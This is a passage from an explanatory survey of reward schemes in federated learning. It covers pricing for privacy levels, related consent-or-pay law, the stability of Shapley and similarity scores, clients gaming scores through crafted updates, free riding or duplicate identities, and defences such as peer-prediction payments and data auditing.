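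### Who loses from lower pay

Clients with the most sensitive data have the strongest reasons to choose a small $\varepsilon$, so they lose the most when more privacy means less pay. An HIV clinic and a sports injury clinic might have equally useful records, but only the HIV clinic would hesitate to contribute with little noise. If the HIV clinic is also small, the noise required for the same $\varepsilon$ removes more of its data's value than it would for a larger clinic.

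Reducing rewards for clients that keep more privacy can also limit privacy to those that don't need the full reward. A large hospital that already has a good model of its own can accept a poor reward and keep its privacy, but a small one that needs the shared model may feel it has to give up privacy to get it.

The person who gives up privacy may not be the one who benefits. In Sim and colleagues' method, the hospital chooses $\varepsilon$, which sets how strongly individual records are protected. The hospital gets a better model for accepting less noise, but its patients bear the risk of a leak, and not all of them will benefit from the model later. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that when low scorers get worse models, the harm may also fall on patients or customers instead of the institution.

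Lower pay can also distort the data. *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2024) gives the example of salaries, where people with very high or very low pay may want more privacy. It describes a quick method that weights each person in proportion to $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, so people who need more noise count for less. Suppose 10 of 100 people have a disease and choose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, while the rest choose $\varepsilon = 2$. On average, the method then estimates that 1.2% have the disease, instead of 10%. Equal weights would remove this bias but raise the standard deviation of the noise from 3.4 to 28 percentage points.

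If low pay drives people with the disease away altogether, the bias gets worse. Kang and colleagues leave this problem to future work but note that pay might partly correct it, because people with the disease who do share their data may earn much more if the platform badly needs it.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ can also reveal private information. If mostly ill people ask for strong privacy, asking for it suggests illness. Chaudhuri and Courtade cite a 2011 result by Ghosh and Roth that no auction that makes honest bidding everyone's best strategy can meaningfully protect both people's data and information about how much they care about privacy.

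### How large should the reduction be?

The main argument for paying clients less when they keep more privacy is that the noise they add harms everyone. Suppose ten hospitals average their estimates, and one adds noise with a variance of 1. The variance of the average goes up by 0.01 for all ten, but the hospital that added the noise bears only its own share of the harm. If its pay doesn't depend on its noise, it will tend to add more than is best for the group.

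Equal pay does have this problem, but Shapley pay can have the opposite one. Return to the two clients with one answer each, and suppose they divide the whole utility between them. If client 2 switches from no noise to $\varepsilon = 1$, the utility falls by 0.30, from 1 to 0.70. Client 2's pay changes like this:

| Pay rule | Without noise | At $\varepsilon = 1$ | Client 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
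| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Under an equal split, client 2 would choose the noise even if its privacy were worth only 0.2 to it, less than the 0.30 that the group loses. Under the Shapley value, it would give up privacy worth 0.4, which is more than the group's loss. The Shapley value reduces client 2's payment too much here because it also counts how much value client 2's data loses when used without client 1's data to make up for the noise.

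Leave-one-out pay leaves part of the money undistributed, but it always makes the client's loss equal the group's loss, because $v(N \setminus \{i\})$ doesn't depend on client $i$'s privacy. So the argument from harm supports some reduction in pay, but not the full reduction under Shapley pay in this example.

Sim and colleagues expect lower rewards to discourage parties from choosing strong privacy out of excessive caution or mistrust. They recognise that some parties might then give up too much privacy, and suggest that the mediator require a minimum level from everyone. The mediator could also lower $\rho$, which makes the rewards more equal.

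A consortium could go further and set one privacy level for everyone, so that nobody gets less for choosing more privacy. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies people who pool data to estimate a statistic and get only the estimate in return. When people choose their own privacy levels, they give too much weight to their own loss of privacy, and the result is far worse than a central planner could achieve. When a designer sets one level and people decide only whether to join, the result is within a constant factor of the planner's.

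A common privacy level has to suit most members, though. If a clinic needs more privacy, either it stays out or everyone adopts its stricter level and loses accuracy. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this loss as a weakness of standard private training, which has to apply the strictest client's level to all. Its method groups clients with similar privacy levels, which reduces the unnecessary noise but means deciding again what each group should earn.

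### What the law says about paying for less privacy

The closest legal rules concern companies and individual consumers, so they apply to a consortium of hospitals mostly by analogy. *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, deals with large online platforms that make users either accept targeted advertising or pay a fee. According to Hunton's *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models*, the board considers that offering only these two options won't produce valid consent in most cases. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion saying that “consent or pay” models should offer real choice* adds that platforms should consider offering an equivalent alternative without a fee.

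This reasoning would count against a scheme that gives patients a useful service only if they accept weak privacy or pay. Its implications for hospitals that negotiate with each other are less clear.

Under the California rules given in Prighter's *Discriminatory Practices*, a business may offer different prices or services to people who exercise their privacy rights only if the difference is reasonably related to the value of their data. If the business can't make a good-faith estimate of that value, it may not offer the difference. JD Supra reports the state attorney general's view that a free product given in exchange for data falls under the same requirements as a cash payment, so a better model given as a reward might too.

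A business also has to document how it calculated the value. The methods reproduced in Prighter's *Calculating the Value of Consumer Data* (2025) include the marginal value of a consumer's data, the total value divided by the number of consumers, and any other practical and reasonably reliable method that the business uses in good faith. This last category could presumably include a Shapley value.

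These methods can justify very different prices. In the example with two noise-free answers, each client's data has a marginal value of 1/3, an average value of 1/2 and, if the platform counts as a member, a Shapley value of 2/9. With millions of consumers, one person's marginal value is usually close to zero, so a business that based its price on marginal value could offer consumers almost nothing for giving up privacy, while one that used the average could offer much more.

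## How stable are the scores, and can clients manipulate them?

A client's share of the rewards can change even when its data and privacy level stay the same, because the scores also depend on how the server combines the updates and partly on chance. A client can also try to raise its score by sending an update designed for that purpose or by joining under two names.

### The same clients under five aggregation methods

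Pejo and colleagues measured the effect of the aggregation method in 2025, with five clients and CIFAR-10 photographs. They repeated each experiment ten times and gave every client two scores. One was GTG-Shapley. The other was a score based on cosine similarity, averaged over the rounds. They compared five aggregation methods:

- federated averaging
- FedProx, which keeps clients' models from drifting far from the shared one
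- FedNova, which corrects for clients doing different amounts of local training
- Krum, which adopts the single update that lies closest to its neighbours
- Zeno, which averages only the updates that do best on trusted data.

In one test the clients had very different amounts of data, and in another they had similar data but a growing share of random labels. The table gives the scores under federated averaging, rescaled to add up to 1. The similarity scores hardly varied between repetitions.

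| Client | Share of data | Similarity | GTG-Shapley | Random labels | Similarity | GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.170 | 0.201 ± 0.022 | 0% | 0.215 | 0.203 ± 0.031 |
| 2 | 51.1% | 0.556 | 0.187 ± 0.030 | 25% | 0.213 | 0.193 ± 0.049 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 0.128 | 0.195 ± 0.019 | 50% | 0.206 | 0.197 ± 0.057 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0.054 | 0.198 ± 0.028 | 75% | 0.193 | 0.218 ± 0.030 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.091 | 0.219 ± 0.028 | 100% | 0.173 | 0.189 ± 0.025 |

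The similarity score rose with the amount of data, while GTG-Shapley gave every client about 0.2, including the one with 51% of the data. Pejo and colleagues take this to mean that similarity measures quantity and GTG-Shapley measures quality. The test with random labels makes the claim about GTG-Shapley hard to believe. A client whose labels were pure noise would get $1,890 of a $10,000 budget, and a client with clean labels would get $2,030. That gap is smaller than the variation between repetitions. The similarity score at least ranked the five clients correctly.

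Switching from federated averaging to FedProx or FedNova changed the GTG-Shapley averages by up to 0.028 in the test with unequal data. It changed the similarity averages by at most 0.001. Pejo and colleagues still conclude that similarity is the more sensitive score, because a statistical test could tell its results apart under different methods. But when a score barely varies between repetitions, such a test detects differences far too small to matter for pay. (They also report a typical difference of 0.17 for similarity in this setting, which doesn't fit averages that differ by 0.001.)

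The robust methods caused larger changes. With Krum, the clients with 75% and 100% random labels got the highest similarity scores, 0.219 and 0.212, and the client with clean labels got the lowest, 0.188. Krum adopts one client's update, so the score measures similarity to the client Krum picked.

When one client deliberately flipped its labels, its GTG-Shapley score was 0.192 under federated averaging and 0.210 under Zeno, the highest of the five. Pejo and colleagues explain that a robust method can dampen a bad update so well that it no longer looks harmful. But the spread across runs was about 0.04, so this could also be chance. With Zeno and random labels, the spread reached 0.10 for some clients, so a payment of about $2,000 would typically change by $1,000 from one run to the next.

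### Do similarity and Shapley scores disagree?

These results agree with those of Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between cosine similarity and Shapley rankings. Ranking the five clients by their average scores gives a correlation between similarity and GTG-Shapley of −0.5 with unequal data and 0.3 with random labels. The studies seem to conflict because they judged similarity by different standards. Pejo and colleagues compared it with the known amount and noisiness of each client's data, and it did well. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues treated the Shapley value as the correct answer, so any disagreement counted against similarity.

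The two similarity scores also differ. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues gave every client's update equal weight. In the study by Pejo and colleagues, a client with more records had more influence on the combined update and so resembled it more. That can't explain the whole pattern, because their printed similarity formula can make one client's score at most about four times another's, and the score of 0.556 is about ten times the score of 0.054. Perhaps their code also multiplies the score by the client's amount of data, which would explain why the score follows data share.

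Normalisation changes the magnitudes of the scores but not their rankings. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtract the lowest score, which exaggerates differences. Pejo and colleagues also shift the scores, because some are negative. Their smallest client kept a score of 0.054, so they can't simply have set the lowest score to zero. Adding the same amount to every score brings the shares closer together. For example, scores of 1 and 3 give shares of 25% and 75%, but adding 10 to both gives 46% and 54%. This could partly explain why the GTG-Shapley scores are all so close to 0.2.

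GTG-Shapley also approximates the Shapley value, whereas Jaramillo Velez and colleagues computed it from every coalition of updates. Their near-zero correlations are averages over runs that differed widely. For skin photographs, the correlation averaged 0.00 with a spread of 0.67, so similarity must have ranked the clients much as the Shapley value did in some runs and nearly the opposite way in others.

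### Averaging over many runs

Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, carried out more than 20,000 training runs with eight aggregation methods and 70 random seeds. The three or five clients in each run held different amounts of similar data, so they took each client's share of the data as its correct score. No aggregation method was reliably the most accurate. Even the best method's scores were off by more than 10% on average when the amounts were very unequal. When the amounts were nearly equal, giving every client the same score was more accurate than using any of the methods.

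Clients could therefore disagree before training starts over which aggregation method to use, because each would prefer the one that rewards it most. To resolve this, *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) proposes averaging scores over 30 repetitions of the whole training, with the server picking one of five aggregation methods at random in each round. The paper compares this with running eight methods once each and averaging their scores.

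The scores from the randomised runs were much more consistent. With three clients holding nearly equal amounts of CIFAR-10 data, the scores' standard deviation was 0.005, compared with 0.057 across the eight methods. The randomised runs had a smaller spread in 94% of the 324 scenarios, and their average was closer to the clients' data shares in 85%.

However, consistent scores can still be wrong. In that same CIFAR-10 setting, the score with the largest error was 27 percentage points away from the client's share of the data, whereas an equal split would typically have been within 5 points. If each client should get about $3,333 of a $10,000 budget, one would be overpaid or underpaid by about $2,700, and nearly the same would happen in every run. One possible reason the error persists is that all 30 runs in a scenario share a random seed, so averaging them can't remove an error that the seed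 causes.

Thirty runs also take thirty times the computing and communication. Geimer and colleagues argue that a few organisations with good hardware can handle this. If the clients train their actual model with a different aggregation method, all 30 runs serve only to compute scores. Each run also sends the server more updates that could leak data.

### Updates designed to change a score

Pejo and colleagues also studied clients that manipulate their scores. In their first attack, a client stops training on its own data and adjusts its update to maximize its score. On census data, the attack roughly doubled or tripled the client's GTG-Shapley score when the clients had similar data, and raised it by about half when they didn't. Some leave-one-out scores rose by thousands of percent, mostly because they had been close to zero.

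The attack requires a client to know the scoring rule, have the server's entire test set, and see the other clients' updates before sending its own. Pejo and colleagues describe this as a worst case, which might arise if a client hosts the server or has help from the network provider. Secure aggregation would hide the other clients' updates, but Fair-Private and Everybody-Else, the scores designed for it, give every client the test set.

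This may not count as an attack, because the update also improves the shared model on the test set. Pejo and colleagues even say that the client deserves its higher score. That depends on whether the improvement carries over to new cases. Suppose the update helps the model memorise 1,000 test patients, so that its measured accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while its accuracy on new patients stays at 90%. The consortium would then be paying for an improvement that doesn't benefit new patients. Even if new patients benefit, the client learned how to make the improvement from the server's test data, so the other members would be paying it for information that the consortium already had.

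A second test set that no client has seen would reveal whether a client had memorised the first. A client that raised its score by cleaning its labels or collecting better records would still do well on the second set, and the score should encourage these improvements.

The second attack lowers a chosen rival's score. The attacker needs only 1% to 3% of the test set, but also needs the other clients' updates. The attack changed the rival's score significantly in every test where clients had different data, presumably because a client with unusual data, such as a children's hospital among adult hospitals, is easier to single out. But the attacker's own score always fell by more than the rival's, so the attack suits a client that wants to hurt a competitor more than one that wants to be paid. Repeating it over several rounds also damaged the model so badly that the server would notice.

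Pejo and colleagues also describe ACE, an earlier attack on cosine scores. A client predicts the next combined model and sends an update that points towards it. This works without good training data because updates that agree with the group get higher scores.

### Free riders

The simplest way to free-ride is to send the shared model back unchanged. With federated averaging, the unchanged model still counts in the average and makes the combined step smaller, so the null-player condition doesn't guarantee this client a score of zero.

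Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and should be 1, and utility is $1 - (w - 1)^2$. Client A's training overshoots to 1.6, for a utility of 0.64. A free rider with the same number of records returns the parameter unchanged at 0, so the average is 0.8 and the utility rises to 0.96. The free rider's Shapley value is half of this 0.32 improvement, or 0.16, which is a sixth of the total. It would get $1,667 of a $10,000 budget without doing any training, and the server could have achieved the same improvement by shortening A's step. If A's training had reached exactly 1, the free rider would have scored −0.125.

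Jaramillo Velez and colleagues avoid this by dividing every update by the total number of clients and adding the results. A client that returns the model unchanged then has no effect on any coalition's model, so it scores zero.

### One client under two names

Suppose A joins the duplicate-data game as two clients with identical data. A's two clients and B now split the 0.6 that this data is worth, so each gets 0.2. A's total rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and B's score falls from 0.3 to 0.2, although neither B's data nor the model has changed. If A joined as nine clients, it would get 0.54 and B would get 0.06.

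Splitting into several participants is profitable under the Shapley value because of symmetry, the property that identical clients get equal scores. Any rule with this property that pays out the whole 0.9 and leaves C at 0.3 has to give each of the three copies 0.2. Geimer and colleagues, however, suggest that the Shapley value's properties are especially important when clients might split in this way.

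A rule is replication-robust if a client can't gain by entering copies of its own data. The Banzhaf value has this property in the duplicate-data game. A's value is 0.3 with one entry and 0.15 for each of two entries, so its total doesn't change. But A does gain if the server rescales the values to fit a budget. A's copy also lowers B's value to 0.15, so A's share of the money rises from 33% to 40%.

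Another approach is to reduce a client's score for every other client with the same data. The table includes a version that halves the Shapley value once for each duplicate:

| Rule, rescaled to a budget | A's share with one entry | A's share with two entries | B's share after A splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Banzhaf value | 33% | 40% | 20% |
| Fair-Private or Everybody-Else | 33% | 50% | 25% |
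| Shapley value, halved for each duplicate | 25% | 22% | 11% |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Halving removes A's reason to split, but the scores no longer add up to the full utility before rescaling. Halving also penalises A and B when they are honest and have the same data, and A can still cut B's share by more than half if it accepts a small loss itself. The server must recognise duplicates too, which it can't do if secure aggregation hides individual updates. Leave-one-out is robust because it gives duplicate data a score of zero.

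Jaramillo Velez and colleagues leave this kind of manipulation out of their threat model. In a consortium of known organisations, the easiest protection is probably a contract that pays each organisation once. A hospital group with two sites is a harder case, because it may have good reasons to join as two clients.

### Paying for agreement

If nobody can check a client's work against correct answers, the server can compare it with other clients' work. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* proposes KFCA, a payment rule based on such comparisons. KFCA comes from peer prediction, a branch of economics that studies how to reward honest reports when the truth is unknown.

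In one version, every client labels the same public examples, which don't need correct labels. In the other, a client reports whether its update raises or lowers each parameter. The server pairs up clients and pays them for agreeing on the same question, minus a penalty for agreeing on unrelated ones:

$$\mathbf{1}[r_1^k = r_2^k] - \mathbf{1}[r_1^p = r_2^q]$$

Here $r_1^k$ is client 1's answer to question $k$, and $p$ and $q$ are two other questions. Each bracket equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise.

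Suppose two clients answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and each is right 90% of the time. They agree on the same question with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and on unrelated questions half the time, so the average payment is the difference, 0.32. Random answers earn zero on average, and so does always answering yes, because the penalty then cancels the reward. A client that reverses all its answers gets −0.32.

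This last result is the main advance over an earlier method, Correlated Agreement. That method uses all the reports to estimate which pairs of answers tend to occur together, and pays for those pairs. A client that consistently swaps yes and no still gets full pay because its answers remain perfectly predictable.

KFCA relies on matching answers being more common than chance and each combination of different answers being less common than chance. For yes-or-no questions, this means each client is right more than half the time. If a fraction $\lambda$ of clients reverse their answers, an honest client in the example earns $0.32(1 - 2\lambda)$ on average, which is positive if fewer than half do. With more than two possible answers, the limit on misreporting depends on which mistakes clients make. KFCA can't detect the manipulation if all clients agree to call cats dogs.

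The experiments fine-tuned language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for general, financial, medical and programming tasks. Honest clients earned between 0.21 and 0.45. Clients that sent zeros or random noise earned about zero, and those that reversed their updates lost between 0.37 and 0.46. However, the clients held equal amounts of data from the same distribution, which makes agreement easier.

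In a test with handwritten digits and very different clients, honest clients still earned more than dishonest ones, but the gap was small (0.039 compared with −0.039). In a factory project where five clients trained a model to detect missing parts on circuit boards, KFCA gave a low reward to the one client with poor data.

Updates earned less the older they were, but they still earned something. A client that stops training saves the cost of training, so the scores discourage this only if the client loses more in pay than it saves. The tests also didn't include a client that sends back the previous round's combined update, which any client can compute from two successive shared models without training.

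The bigger problem is that the scores measure agreement rather than contribution. If one client has only seen cats and another only dogs, the server can't use either's answers to predict the other's, and both score zero. The adult and children's hospitals could have the same problem. In the duplicate-data game, suppose A and B always agree with each other and agree with C 70% of the time. With balanced answers, A and B score 0.35 each and C scores 0.2, so A gets 39% of the total. If A joins twice, its two entries also agree with each other, and its share rises to 57%. Splitting also undermines the honest majority that the guarantee requires, because the majority is counted by entry rather than by organisation.

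Computing the payments requires someone to see pairs of individual reports. The version in which clients report update directions is therefore incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation, and even one bit per parameter can reveal a good deal about the data. Answers to public questions reveal less, but the clients must first agree on the questions. The KFCA paper leaves to future work both the information leaked by reports and the problem of clients with several identities.

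### Auditing the data before training

Auditing tries to stop bad data before it becomes a bad update. Kumar, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation and Verifiable Client Contribution*, propose a method called FAVD, which works as follows:

1. Each client uses its model to turn every record into a short list of numbers $z$, and sorts these lists into clusters.
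2. It sends the server the average and the covariance (a measure of spread) of each cluster, with added noise.
3. The server combines the summaries into one description of everybody's data, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
4. Each client measures how far each of its records is from that description, and trains only on those below a chosen limit.

The distance is

$$(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

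For a single number with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a record at 60 has a distance of 1 and a record at 80 has a distance of 9.

Kumar and colleagues tested FAVD against clients that subtly altered some of their images. On tumour slides from five hospitals, one of them malicious, the altered images reduced the model's accuracy by 14.9 percentage points without a defence and by 2.5 points with FAVD. With FedBary and FedCE, two methods from earlier sections, accuracy fell by 3.5 and 3.9 points. On a small set of chest X-rays, accuracy still fell by 18.4 points with FAVD, compared with 31.9 without a defence. The audit increased running time by less than a tenth.

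The filter uses only the images, so it doesn't catch flipped labels, which Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. It may also discard good records that are unusual. It selects records but doesn't determine how much a client should be paid. For payment, Kumar and colleagues offer a consistency score, which checks whether a client's model is about as far from the average honest model as other honest models are. Computing this score requires knowing which clients are honest. Researchers know this in an experiment, but in a real project the audit is supposed to find it out.

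Clients run the filter on their own machines, so a dishonest client could skip it. Kumar and colleagues assume that the audit and the training take place in trusted hardware, which can prove that a client ran the agreed program without revealing the client's data. But the hardware can't prove that the records are genuine or that their labels are correct.

The server also needs a summary of each client's data, which plain federated averaging doesn't require. If a cluster contains only one patient, its average describes that patient exactly, apart from the noise. Adding more noise protects the patient better but makes the summary less accurate for the filter. Changing the amount of noise made little difference to the results in most tests, but it affected the chest X-ray results more.

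Secure aggregation worsens the conflict because hiding updates also makes malicious clients harder to detect, as Xhemrishi and colleagues point out. In a consortium of hospitals, unlike a network of phones, an independent auditor could visit each client and check a random sample of records. The server would learn only whether the hospital passed. The auditor could catch wrong labels and invented patients that no filter would find, but one more outsider would see the sampled patients' files.
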